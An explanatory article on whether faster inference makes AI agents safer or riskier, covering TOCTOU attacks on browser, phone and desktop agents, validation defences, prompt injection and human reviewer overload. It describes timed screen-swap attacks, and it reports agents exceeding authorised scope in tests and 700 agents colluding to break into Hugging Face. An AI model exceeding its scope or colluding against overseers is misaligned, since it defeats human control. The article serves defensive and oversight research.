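# Does faster inference make AI agents safer or more dangerous in open environments?

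## What inference speed is and how it changes an agent's pace

Inference is the process of running a trained AI model to turn an input into an output, and inference speed is how quickly this happens. For a chatbot, speed mostly affects how long someone waits for a reply. An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a task by taking actions, such as opening web pages, running code, sending messages and placing orders. Its speed also determines how old its information is when it acts and how much it can do before anyone checks its work. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began selling versions of their strongest models that run several times faster than the ordinary ones, and people disagree about whether this makes agents safer or more dangerous.

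### The agent loop and its clock

An agent works in a loop. The model receives the task and whatever the agent can currently observe, such as a web page or a log file. It reasons and chooses an action, a tool carries the action out, and the result becomes part of the next input. Each round is an agent step, and a long task may take hundreds. The chip maker Cerebras (2026) points out that a delay in generating text recurs at every step, so the total delay grows with the length of the task.

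Language models write in tokens, fragments of text that average about three-quarters of an English word. Inference latency is the time a model takes to produce its output after it receives its input. It consists of the time to first token, which is the wait before any output appears, and the time to generate the rest, which depends on the model's speed in tokens per second. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, and those tokens take time even if the user never sees them.

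People use "throughput" in at least two ways. Vercel's *GPT-6 Astra (Fast)*, a page from a company that routes requests to model providers, uses it for the typical tokens per second on live traffic. Chip engineers usually mean a system's total output across all the requests it is serving, and the word has that meaning below. A data centre can double its throughput by doubling its machines without shortening any agent's wait.

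Put together, the time for one step is roughly:

step time = time to first token + (tokens written ÷ tokens per second) + tool time

Tool time covers everything that happens outside the model: a page loading, a database answering, a test suite running.

### How fast leading models run

OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (August 2026) announced the highest speed published so far for a leading model. The new service tier ran GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's most intelligent model, at up to 750 output tokens per second on Cerebras hardware. That was up to 14 times the Standard rate, which would therefore be about 54 tokens per second. Only select customers had access at first.

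OpenAI has since brought the tier to stronger models, though at fewer tokens per second. GPT-6 Astra in Ultrafast mode reaches 300 tokens per second and costs six times the Standard price, according to a report from OpenAI's September developer conference (赛博禅心, 2026, *OpenAI年度发布会实录*). This version runs on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026) puts its speed at up to 8 times Standard, which would make Standard about 38 tokens per second. OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ* now lists GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol as the models available to customers in Ultrafast.

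Smaller speedups cost less. OpenAI's *Fast mode* documentation lists speeds of up to 2.5 times Standard, at double the price for GPT-5.6 Sol. In February 2026, Anthropic released a version of Claude Opus 4.6 that ran 2.5 times faster at six times the normal price, according to programmer Simon Willison's *16 posts tagged “llm-performance”*.

Nearly all of these numbers come from companies that sell fast inference, and the "up to" figures are maximums. They are still accurate enough to show the rough scale. OpenAI's strongest models generate about 40 to 60 tokens per second at the ordinary price, and 300 to 750 for customers who pay for the fastest service.

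### Why a 12-fold gain in generation is a 4-fold gain in pace

Suppose an agent writes 600 tokens per step and its tools take 2 seconds. For simplicity, this example leaves out the wait for the first token.

| Tokens per second | Generation | Tools | Whole step | Steps per minute | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 s | 2 s | 12 s | 5 | – |
| 300 | 2 s | 2 s | 4 s | 15 | 3× |
| 750 | 0.8 s | 2 s | 2.8 s | 21 | 4.3× |
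| Unlimited | 0 s | 2 s | 2 s | 30 | 6× |

Going from 60 to 750 tokens per second makes generation 12.5 times faster but the whole step only 4.3 times faster. Even an infinitely fast model would make the step only six times faster, because the tools would still take 2 seconds. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which states that the gain from speeding up one part of a process is limited by the share of time that part originally took.

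Measurements show the same shortfall. On a sample of GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks in fields such as law, finance and engineering, Cerebras found that GPT-5.6 Sol in Ultrafast mode finished the same work 5.6 times faster than on the standard service. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions where generation dominates, the gain was 6.9 times. Both fall well below 14. If generation really ran 14 times faster throughout, the GDPval figure would mean that it had filled about 88% of the original time, and that everything else now fills nearly two-thirds of what remains. (The 14 is a maximum, so these shares are only rough.)

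Once generation is fast, the remaining delays are worth reducing, and OpenAI has been doing so. When it launched an earlier fast coding model in February 2026, it kept one connection open between the agent and the server instead of starting a new request each time. TechInformed reported that this and other changes cut the overhead of each round trip by 80% and the time to first token by 50%. In September, according to 赛博禅心, OpenAI announced a further improvement to its programming interface that made tool calls over 30% faster and first tokens over 45% faster. At the same event, it introduced a service in which a model called Luna picks from a preset list of options in a few tenths of a second. Such a choice requires hardly any text, so an agent that only needs to choose can already act faster than the table suggests.

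Fast output can also overwhelm whatever has to process it. In 2024 Willison described web pages that stuttered because the chip company Groq served model output faster than the browser could redraw the text for each new token. The fix was to slow the output to a rate the browser could handle. The problem is more serious for safety checks, because a one-second check lengthens the 12-second step by 8% and the 2.8-second step by 36%.

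### Where the speed comes from

How a developer makes an agent faster matters for safety. Better hardware or serving software can run the same model faster without changing the agent's judgement. A developer can also use a smaller model or have the model reason less before it acts, but either of these changes the agent's judgement.

Cerebras's work on GPT-5.6 Sol is a fairly pure example of faster serving. On ordinary graphics chips, a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) sit in memory chips beside the processor, which must fetch them for every token. For large models, this transfer limits speed more than the arithmetic does. Adding chips raises throughput but need not speed up any one response, because the chips must keep synchronising. Cerebras makes a single chip from an entire silicon wafer, with 44 gigabytes of memory right next to 900,000 processing cores.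 It splits the model by layers across several wafers, so that only intermediate results pass between them. Cerebras states that the weights, numerical precision and reasoning settings are identical to those on the standard service. If so, the agent makes the same decisions sooner.

A model heavily altered for speed may no longer make the decisions the original would. Willison also notes a benchmark by the testing firm Artificial Analysis in which one open model, gpt-oss-120b, performed inconsistently across the companies that hosted it. Some providers gain speed by storing weights less precisely, a technique called quantisation. The startup Taalas serves a small 2024 model, Llama 3.1 8B, at 17,000 tokens per second, and describes its version as "aggressively quantized", with some weights stored in three bits.

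The change is easier to see with a smaller model. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark wrote over 1,000 tokens per second at its launch in February 2026. OpenAI called it "a smaller version" of GPT-5.3-Codex, though its name suggests the same model running faster. Willison asked both models to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. Spark was much faster, but its pelican was clearly worse and looked like an orange duck fused with the bicycle frame. One drawing is weak evidence about judgement, but it does show that the two models are different agents.

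Reducing the number of tokens an agent generates while reasoning also shortens a step, even at the same generation rate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* developer page lists five settings for reasoning effort, from "low" to "max". If a lower setting halved the 600 tokens in the example, the step would take 7 seconds instead of 12 on the same hardware. The agent would also have thought half as much, and timed experiments can test whether its decisions would then be worse. Effort and serving speed are separate controls, so an operator can combine fast serving with high effort and use part of the saved time for more thought.

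New models complicate the comparison further because they change speed and behaviour together. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch post reports that in simulations on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. The post also describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will exceed its authorised scope. Without production safeguards, Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did. These results don't show that speed made the agent more capable or better behaved, because the models themselves differ. Isolating the effect of speed requires running the same agent at two speeds.

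### A faster agent and a larger crowd of agents

An operator can also get more done per minute by running several agents at once. Four agents that each take 12 seconds per step complete 20 steps a minute in total, while one agent at 2.8 seconds per step completes about 21. A person reviewing every action would have nearly the same amount of work in either case.

Each of the four slow agents acts on a page it read at least 10 seconds earlier, while the fast agent acts less than a second after reading its page. Extra agents also don't save time when every step depends on the one before. A chain of 50 such steps takes 10 minutes at the slow pace and 2 minutes 20 seconds at the fast one, regardless of how many other agents are available. Running slow agents in parallel therefore gives the overseer much of the same burden as running a fast agent, but doesn't give the agents fresher information.

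### Open environments and the three speeds

An agent's pace matters much less when nothing changes while it works, as with a maths problem or a copy of a program on an isolated test machine. An open environment changes on its own and contains people, programs or content that the agent's operator does not control. Markets, computer networks, public roads and the live web are examples. Prices move, other buyers take the last ticket, and a stranger can plant text on a web page in the hope that an agent will obey it.

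Several of the uses OpenAI proposes for Ultrafast are in such settings. The company suggests assessing financial transactions "while conditions are still changing" and resolving checkout problems while the shopper is still deciding. Its own engineers use the mode during outages, when both the failing system and the evidence about it keep changing. The model reads logs, suggests the next checks and helps prepare a fix, but the engineers "remain responsible for judgment and deployment," so the speed of the whole process still depends on people.

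Three speeds matter in an open environment: how often the facts relevant to the task change, how fast the agent acts, which is set by its step time, and how quickly an overseer, whether a person or a monitoring program, can notice a bad action, understand it and stop it.

An agent might buy parts from a website where the stock changes about once a minute, under a supervisor who checks on it once a minute. At 12 seconds per step, the agent acts on the stock level 10 seconds after reading it and takes 5 steps between checks. At 2.8 seconds per step, the delay shrinks to 0.8 seconds, so the stock is far less likely to have changed in between. But the agent now takes 21 steps between checks, which leaves the supervisor further behind. The supervisor can't keep up by reading everything either, because a model at 750 tokens per second writes in one second what a person needs more than two minutes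 to read.

The environment's speed doesn't stay fixed either. If the other buyers on the site are agents that get the same upgrade, the stock will change faster and the agent will lose some of the advantage of having more current information, but its supervisor will still lag behind.

People disagree about safety largely because they disagree about which of these gaps matters more. Some think faster agents are safer because they act before the facts they checked have changed and give attackers less time to change them. Engineers call the interval between checking and acting a TOCTOU window, for "time of check to time of use". Others think faster agents are more dangerous because they can complete a harmful series of actions before any person or program can stop them. A third group thinks overall speed is the wrong thing to argue about, and would let agents run fast while deliberately delaying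 actions that can't be undone.

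## The case that faster agents are safer: less time for the world to change

The case for speed rests on the TOCTOU window, the interval between when an agent looks at a page and when it acts. A faster model shortens this window even if its decisions are no better, so the page has less time to change before the agent acts.

A precaution that slows an agent down can also make it easier to attack. In *Mind the Gap*, a study of agents that operate Android phones, Qian, Qian and colleagues (2026) noted that forced reasoning delays, a common safety measure, give an attacker more time to swap the screen while the agent reasons about an old screenshot. Supporters of speed can add that a fast defensive agent contains a breach sooner.

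### The same click on a different button

Programmers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. On Unix systems, a privileged program might check that a file name pointed to a harmless file and then open the file by that name. An attacker who swapped the file between the two steps could make the program open a different file.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, carried the idea over to agents that operate a web browser. Let t_c be the moment the agent captures the page and t_u the moment its action reaches the page. The time between them is the TOCTOU window. Write s_c and s_u for the state of the page at those two moments, and Bind(a, s) for the element or value that action a refers to when the page is in state s. A vulnerability occurs when

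s_c ≠ s_u and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u)

In words, the page has changed, and the same action now refers to something else. The second condition matters more, because a site can redraw its whole footer without harm as long as "click the blue button" still picks out the same button. On the Forbes homepage, the researchers found an advertisement that loads late and partly covers the area a reader would click. An agent that looked before the advertisement appeared can click it and end up on the advertiser's page without any attack.

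Jiang and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change:

- **Layout.** A subscription pop-up appears exactly where the "Enter" button was, and the agent clicks on the pop-up.
- **Data.** A user tells the agent to buy a plane ticket if it costs $600 or less. The agent sees $500 and decides to buy, but the price rises to $700 before it clicks.
- **Expiry.** A one-time password runs out before the agent submits it.

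Expiry fits the formula least well, since the code and the box it goes into stay the same and only the code's validity lapses. The harm is also different, because the server rejects the old code and offers a new one. An agent that always takes longer than the code lasts may keep retrying and never log in.

### How often agents miss the change

Jiang and colleagues built a benchmark called DynWeb to test for these failures. It has nine purpose-built pages that change on a fixed timetable, and the researchers added five cases on real sites: rotating promotions on eBay and Amazon, live prices on Yahoo Finance and CoinMarketCap, and a shared Google Sheet. They ran ten popular open-source agents on all 14 cases. Each step of model reasoning typically took 5 to 15 seconds.

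Every agent failed on at least one kind of change, and seven of the ten failed all 14 cases. Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use resisted every layout change but failed everything else. The other seven click on screen coordinates, so they hit whatever has moved there. These three specify the page element itself, so the click either follows the element or fails harmlessly. Specifying the element doesn't help when the button stays in place but the price behind it changes.

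These results don't measure how often such accidents happen in ordinary use, because the built pages are timed to change between the agent's look and its click. Some of the failures are also mild, such as reporting a Bitcoin price that is a few seconds out of date. But the study does show that current agents rarely notice when a relevant change happens between their look and their click.

An earlier paper, *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025; not the Android paper), looked at a different gap, between two tool calls. An agent might read a calendar in one call and book a meeting in a later one, assuming the slot is still free. Lilienthal and Hong started with 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a test suite in which agents handle banking, Slack messages, travel and office work. They removed the tasks about planted instructions and those that needed only one call, which left 66. They reviewed these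 by hand and judged that 56 contained a possible TOCTOU flaw. They named the collection TOCTOU-Bench.

Each of the 56 tasks left an opening for an accident, and it counted whether or not anyone exploited it. With GPT-4o, the two calls in a vulnerable pair were on average 1.70 seconds apart in the Slack tasks.

The research base is small. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of the field, lists only these two papers in its TOCTOU category. Work on phones and desktop computers adds a little more.

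### What a shorter window gains against chance

Suppose relevant changes happen at random, once a minute on average, and independently of what the agent does. Then the chance of at least one change within w seconds is 1 − exp(−w/60).

| Window | Chance for one action | Chance of at least one in 50 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 15% | over 99.9% |
| 1 s | 1.7% | 57% |
| 0.13 s | 0.2% | 10% |

For short delays, the chance that something changes while an agent is thinking is almost proportional to the length of the delay, so an agent that thinks ten times faster runs into roughly a tenth as many changes. Cutting the parts buyer's delay from 10 seconds to 0.8, as in the previous section, would lower its risk per action from 15% to 1.3% without any change in its judgement.

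Some of the safety gain is lost if the operator uses the extra speed to take more actions. The slow buyer, taking 5 actions a minute with a 15% risk on each, acts on outdated information about 0.77 times a minute. The fast buyer, taking 21 actions a minute with a 1.3% risk on each, does so about 0.28 times a minute, which is still safer, but by a factor of less than three.

Many real pages change shortly after they load and then settle down, rather than changing at random. If an advertisement appears three seconds after the agent looks, it affects only agents that take longer than three seconds to act. Cutting the delay from ten seconds to five wouldn't help, but cutting it from five to two would solve the problem. *One Step, Four Clocks* (Chen and Wang, 2026) reports this kind of threshold with a notification that vanished after 4 seconds. The agent, running the open model Qwen3.8-27B, needed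 5.3 seconds to respond. It clicked correctly every time when the screen was held still until it responded, and failed every time when the screen kept running.

### An attacker who watches the agent

The calculation holds only if the changes are unrelated to the agent. An attacker who can tell when the agent has looked can time a change to fall inside the window. If the attacker can alter the screen r seconds after the agent looks, this works whenever r is smaller than w. The risk then no longer varies smoothly with w, as it does in the table, and making the agent faster helps only if it brings w below r.

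That reaction time can be very short. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, measured the gap between screenshot and action for a desktop agent running Claude Opus 4.6. It averaged 6.51 seconds over ten tasks and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. Drawing a new window or changing a web page takes tens of milliseconds. Xu's attacking program waited a full second after each screenshot, and in one set of 45 trials it still captured every click that the agent had intended for a "Place Order" button. (Two other models did better in that set, but only because they clicked slightly lower on the screen. Xu expects that an attacker who knew this would simply adjust.)

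Suppose an attacker needs 50 milliseconds. An agent that takes ten seconds to act gives the attacker 200 times as long as necessary, and one that takes 0.8 seconds gives 16 times as long, so the attacker beats both. To win by speed alone, an agent would have to look, think and click within 50 milliseconds, which is far faster than any of the services described earlier.

The attacker does need to know when the agent looks. Xu assumes that the attacker already has a program running on the same computer. In the phone attacks that Qian and colleagues tested, a malicious app can detect when the agent has opened it, and each agent's delays were stable enough to measure in advance. These delays ranged from 4.18 to 15.43 seconds, and attacks that needed only one misdirected action succeeded every time on all six agents.

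An attacker running a hostile website has less information about the agent's timing. The attacker knows when the page loaded and can schedule a change for a few seconds later, but may have to guess when the agent takes its screenshot. A rough guess is good enough against a slow agent, but a faster one leaves a shorter window that requires a better guess, so speed regains some of its value here. Speed also shuts out slow attackers, such as a person watching by eye or a program that has to consult its own language model before choosing what to change.

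### Looking again costs less than thinking faster

Before acting, an agent can check whether the page has changed, which Jiang and colleagues call pre-execution validation. When the agent captures the page, a monitor in the browser starts to record every added or removed element, every edit to the text and every change in an element's size. The monitor runs while the model thinks, so it adds almost no delay. The system reads the record immediately before the action and goes ahead if it is empty. Otherwise, it cancels the action and alerts the user.

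The researchers added this check to a sample agent from OpenAI that had failed all 14 cases. They ran each case ten times, and the agent never again acted on a changed page. Adding a warning about page updates to the agent's instructions made no measurable difference, which makes sense because the model still can't see what happened after its screenshot.

Validation reduced the window from about 10 seconds to 0.13, a factor of 77, and added less than 0.05 seconds to each step. A 14-fold speedup, the most that OpenAI has advertised for Ultrafast, would reduce the 10 seconds only to about 0.7. A faster model would therefore shorten the window less than validation does, and it would be more expensive.

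The check also makes the window harder to predict. The only window left opens after the model finishes thinking, which happens at a variable time, rather than when the agent looks. Jiang and colleagues work out a simple case in which thinking is equally likely to take any time between a and b seconds. If the remaining window lasts w seconds, an attacker who picks the best moment succeeds with probability at most w/(b − a). For thinking times of 10 to 15 seconds and a window of 0.13 seconds, that is 2.6%. Attackers did worse in practice, with a change timed for 13 seconds succeeding in 2 of 1,000 trials and one at a random time between 10 and 15 seconds succeeding in 3 of 1,000.

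The same formula suggests that once an agent validates, a faster model could make the small remaining gap easier to hit. If a model is ten times faster and its thinking time varies from 1 to 1.5 seconds, the attacker has to guess within a range of only half a second, and the ceiling rises from 2.6% to 26%. The real rate would probably be much lower, as it was in the trials, but nobody seems to have tested it.

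Validation detects only the kinds of change it checks for. Xu built a version for desktop computers that, in under 0.1 seconds, compares a fresh screenshot with the old one and looks for new windows. It stopped all 180 attacks of two visible kinds, but almost none of the 45 attacks that altered a web page's behaviour without changing its appearance. Xu concludes that a desktop agent also needs to check the page's underlying structure. Jiang's monitor checks that structure, but it can't detect another program's window moving over the browser.

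### Where validation still needs a fast model

A validator also raises false alarms. Web pages often change for harmless reasons, such as a refreshed advertisement, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that these changes can cause needless pauses. On a page that changes once every five seconds on average, a ten-second agent would have to cancel about 86% of its actions, compared with about 15% for a 0.8-second agent. Validation makes the slow agent safe but may also make it useless, which is probably the best remaining argument for speed.

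An experiment by Chen and Wang supports the case for faster agents. An agent had to click on a balloon drifting across the screen. At 2 pixels per second, it hit the balloon every time if it stuck to its original click. If it noticed the movement and ran the model again, it missed every time, because the balloon had moved again by the time the second run finished. When the balloon jumped once and then stayed still, rethinking succeeded 99 times in 100. An agent that rethinks therefore needs either an environment that stops changing or a model fast enough to keep up with the changes.

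The controller (the software that runs the model and sends its clicks) could also keep the decision to click and update only the coordinates from the newest screenshot. This took about a thousandth of a second, compared with up to six extra seconds for another call to the model. It succeeded every time at 4 pixels per second, where both of the other methods failed.

Updating the coordinates doesn't always help, though. In another of their tasks, a trading signal reversed while the agent was thinking, which changed the right action. The agent needed a new decision, and only a faster one would have arrived in time. Similarly, if a password expires before a slow model can type it, validation can stop the agent from submitting the expired one but can't log the agent in.

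### Taking the model out of the gap

For tool calls, Lilienthal and Hong tried tool fusing, which joins the check and the action into a single operation so that the model no longer runs between them. With the same model, the gap in the Slack tasks fell from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

Fusing tools works for conditions that a programmer can write down beforehand, such as "book the room if it is still free". It can't handle a condition that takes judgement, such as whether a customer's reply sounds angry, because the model has to read the reply before it acts. Fusing also requires knowing which calls to join. The researchers' automatic detector found only 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's reference solutions, and 14% in the plans the agent actually made. Combining the detector with fused tools and rewritten user requests reduced the share of runs containing a vulnerability only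 from 12% to 8%. It isn't clear how that 12% relates to the 56 of 66 tasks the researchers had marked as vulnerable, so the overall benefit is uncertain.

Some windows between approval and action don't depend on inference speed. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) considers an agent that prepares a software release with a manager's approval, which the manager then withdraws. LangChain and the OpenHands SDK, two toolkits for building agents, carry out approved calls without rechecking the approval. The paper proposes a single-use permit that expires and that the receiving system checks when it makes the change. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a longer window, in which a user approves a tool, its developer later changes the code, and the approval carries over. That window could stay open for weeks, so saving nine seconds of inference would make no difference. The paper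 proposes tying each approval to a fingerprint of the exact code, so that any update triggers a new review.

Browsers could close the last 0.13-second gap in a similar way. Jiang and colleagues suggest letting an agent briefly freeze the part of a page it is about to use. Or the agent could send a precondition with its action, such as "click only if this is still the same button", and the browser would test the condition and perform the click as one indivisible step. With either feature, a change to the page would not make the agent click on the wrong thing, however long it spent thinking.

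### No direct test of speed

No published study appears to have run one agent at two inference speeds on changing pages and counted how often it acts on the wrong target. Jiang and colleagues compared different agents, and Xu compared different models. DynWeb would suit this experiment because its pages change on a timetable, and an operator could run it on the standard and fast versions of the same model.

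The closest substitute for a direct test comes from Chen and Wang, who ran the same 27-billion-parameter model under two controllers. Their own controller responded 6.9 times faster than the other. With 16 seconds to respond, the fast version succeeded in 100% of trials and the slow one in 88%. With 8 seconds, the fast version still succeeded every time and the slow one never did. With 1 second, both failed. This is good evidence that a faster system can make an unchanged model succeed where it would otherwise fail. It isn't a clean test of inference speed, because the new controller also kept a shorter history, skipped some calls to the model and could update a click at the last moment. The results also measure task completion rather than safety, since failures such as missing a balloon harm nobody.

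Another comparison held all timing fixed and varied only which screenshot supplied the coordinates. Success on the faster balloons rose from 0% to 100%. This complicates the argument for speed, because the agent needed fresh information and got it without becoming any faster.

In *Why Are GUI Agents Correct but Late?*, Dong, Qian and colleagues (2026) isolated delay in a different way, by having a model prepare its possible responses before a prompt appeared on the screen for 650 milliseconds. When the prompt came, the model only had to pick one. It responded correctly and in time in 33 of 42 trials, compared with 21 when the same model composed its answer after seeing the prompt. Neither version pressed a wrong key, so the delay caused missed chances but no harmful actions.

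Other work supports this view but doesn't settle the question. *ARE* (2025) found that generation time strongly affects scores on time-sensitive tasks, and *RT-Safe* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) recorded far more collisions when a simulated street scene kept changing while the model was reasoning. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a review of research on robots and similar agents, recommends that evaluations report how old the observation behind each action was. The effect of speed would be much easier to see if security researchers reported this too.

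### When the adversary writes the page

All of this assumes that the agent's observation was accurate when the agent made it. The security researchers Raghavan and Schneier (2025) question that assumption in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*. They start from the "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act), which US Air Force Colonel John Boyd devised to describe how fighter pilots make decisions. A pilot who went through the loop faster than an opponent could act on current information while the opponent was still reacting to the previous situation. The case for fast agents uses roughly the same reasoning, decades later.

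Raghavan and Schneier argue that speed loses this advantage when an attacker supplies the observations. In a prompt injection attack, a stranger plants text on a page for an agent to obey. The text is malicious from the start, so acting on it one second after reading it is no safer than acting ten seconds after. They add that a faster loop leaves less time for verification: "Millisecond decisions result in millisecond compromises." They also say that an agent can be any two of fast, smart and secure, but not all three.

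The best reply is that prompt injection and TOCTOU are different problems. Prompt injection puts malicious instructions in what the agent reads, whereas in a TOCTOU attack the agent reasons correctly about an innocent-looking page that changes before it acts. Xu points out that defences against malicious prompts can't help here, because there is no malicious prompt to find. Jiang and colleagues exclude injection from their study. An agent immune to injection could still buy the $700 ticket, but would be less likely to if it were faster.

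The reply works well for accidents and for pages with honest owners, but it is weaker for hostile sites. Jiang's attacker controls the whole page, and can plant text on it as well as move a button at the right moment. If the agent is open to both attacks, closing the TOCTOU window still leaves the attacker able to use planted text, which needs no timing.

The trilemma also looks too strict for this problem. Pre-execution validation is secure against the changes it checks for, and it takes a twentieth of a second. It is that fast because it only compares the page with an earlier version, without interpreting the content. Detecting text meant to manipulate the agent requires understanding what the text means, and nobody has a check for that which is both quick and reliable.

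Whether faster inference leaves more time for verification depends on how the operator uses the time saved. An agent that used to think for 10 seconds and now needs 0.8 could spend the other 9.2 checking its inputs, which at 750 tokens per second allows about 6,900 tokens of scrutiny. Raghavan and Schneier would object that a model can't reliably check its own inputs, because the checker has the same weakness as the agent. The page would also be ten seconds old again by the end of the check, so the agent would still need a quick validation before it acted. If the operator skips the scrutiny and uses all the saved time to make the agent act faster, an agent that has obeyed a planted instruction can do more damage before its supervisor next checks on it.

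## The case that faster agents are more dangerous: people cannot keep up

To stop a bad action, a supervisor has to notice it, work out what it would do, decide it is wrong and cancel it. That takes seconds for a simple command, and minutes for one whose effects depend on the rest of the system. Faster inference doesn't shorten that time, so a faster agent does more before anyone can stop it.

After fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh (2026) argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* that agents "move fast" and work across many systems at once, so a small mistake can cascade through everything that depends on it. If an agent takes v actions a minute and a person needs T minutes to stop it, the agent will take about v × T more actions after the first bad one. With a two-minute response, the parts-buying agent from earlier would take 10 more actions at its slow pace and 42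 at its fast one.

The formula matters most when each action adds to the harm, as when an agent emails customers one by one, and much less when a single action does all the damage.

### A warning from the control room

This worry is much older than language models. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) studied people who monitor automated factories and aircraft. Designers install a computer because it controls the process better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that the computer is working. If the computer decides faster than a person and takes more into account, nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

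Bainbridge concluded that if people must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to make those decisions by methods and at a rate that people can follow, even when this is technically less efficient. Opponents of fast agents could make almost the same argument.

The paper also reports that operators who ran a plant by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly acts on very little information, and the faster the agent, the more they have to catch up on.

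Some of Bainbridge's other points have little to do with speed. Operators lose skills they don't practise, and lose them fastest when the automation works well. After about half an hour, even a motivated person can't keep watching a display on which little happens. This limit slightly favours fast agents, because a job that takes half an hour instead of two hours is easier to watch to the end, if the supervisor can follow it at all.

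Bainbridge called for reliable automatic responses to failures that unfold within seconds, rather than for slowing everything down. If engineers can't provide such a response and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, Bainbridge argued, they shouldn't build the plant. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should shut itself down. A person is useful when the process can be left alone for several minutes while they work out what is wrong.

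In one respect, agents are easier to supervise than a chemical reactor or an aircraft in flight. An operator can usually pause an agent between actions without making anything worse, although this only helps if someone requests the pause in time.

### When reviews pile up

In practice, nobody reviews every step. Suppose an agent takes 10 seconds per step, and one step in ten needs a review that takes a person 30 seconds. Whether the person keeps up depends on the reviewer load:

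reviewer load = reviews arriving per minute × minutes per review

The agent takes six steps a minute and one step in ten needs review, so 0.6 reviews arrive each minute. Each review takes half a minute, so the load, meaning the minutes of review work that arrive each minute, is 0.3, and the reviewer is free 70% of the time. If the load exceeds 1, a single reviewer falls further and further behind.

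| Agent's pace | Reviews arriving per minute | Reviewer load | Average wait before a review starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.6 | 0.3 | about 5 seconds |
| 3× | 1.8 | 0.9 | about 2 minutes |
| 10× | 6 | 3 | keeps growing |

At ten times the pace, six reviews arrive each minute, but the reviewer finishes only two. After ten minutes, 40 reviews are waiting, which is 20 minutes of work. By the time the reviewer reaches the newest of them, the agent has taken another 1,200 steps.

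Long waits begin before the load reaches 1. Under the table's assumption that steps needing review arrive at random, they sometimes bunch together, and a reviewer with little spare time clears the backlog slowly. Tripling the agent's speed makes the average wait more than 20 times longer, even though the reviewer can still barely keep up.

The 30-second review time is an assumption. If each review took three minutes, which seems quite possible for an unfamiliar database command, even the slow agent would produce a load of 1.8. Many people who supervise agents at today's ordinary speeds may already be past the limit.

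An organisation can bring the load back down. If four reviewers shared the fast agent's work, each would have a load of 0.75. Reviewing one step in a hundred, instead of one in ten, would return the load to the original 0.3, but then something has to pick out the step that most needs review. Cutting each review to three seconds would have the same effect on the load, but would give the reviewer time to do little more than glance at the command.

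### Ten slow agents or one fast one

The same arithmetic applies to large numbers of agents. Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, argues that large swarms of agents "should be outlawed". Davenport, who co-wrote a book on AI agents, thinks a human can stay in the loop only with a small group, "perhaps fewer than ten", because nobody can keep track of everything a larger group is doing. Davenport cites a test of 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work individually but found a way to exchange messages. Of these, 700 went on to break into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

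Davenport bases the argument on the number of agents and doesn't mention inference speed. But one fast agent makes about as much work for a reviewer as several slow ones. If one person can't keep up with ten ordinary agents, they probably can't keep up with a single agent working ten times as fast, and a ban on swarms wouldn't cover that agent.

The comparison is inexact because a reviewer following one fast agent has only one task to keep in mind, while ten agents may be doing ten unrelated things or, as in the Hugging Face case, coordinating with each other. The limit of ten is also Davenport's judgement, not a measurement. According to the essay, researchers at Google DeepMind hope agents will monitor each other but admit nobody has worked out how. Davenport thinks people will have to do the monitoring.

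### Making the agent wait

A backlog builds up only if the agent carries on without an answer. Many agents instead stop and ask for permission, so they can't get ahead of the reviewer. The drawback, according to The Cipher Brief's military opinion piece *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed*, is that with a person at the "decide" step, "the cycle runs at human speed".

In the example, the slow agent takes 130 seconds to complete ten steps and one review, which accounts for 30 of those seconds. The agent that is ten times faster takes 40 seconds, because the review still takes 30. It is therefore only 3.25 times faster overall, and it keeps the reviewer busy 75% of the time instead of 23%.

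This arrangement gives the reviewer as much time as they want for each decision. The best evidence on whether people use that time comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code is the company's coding agent. In manual mode, it asks the user to approve individual commands. In auto mode, an AI classifier decides instead.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. 143 testers (13.6%) caught it, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

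Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's block rate stayed flat.

The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked only 6 that the classifier allowed. Adding a tester as a second check after the classifier would therefore have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own code at risk, and may have approved commands they would have questioned at their own company.

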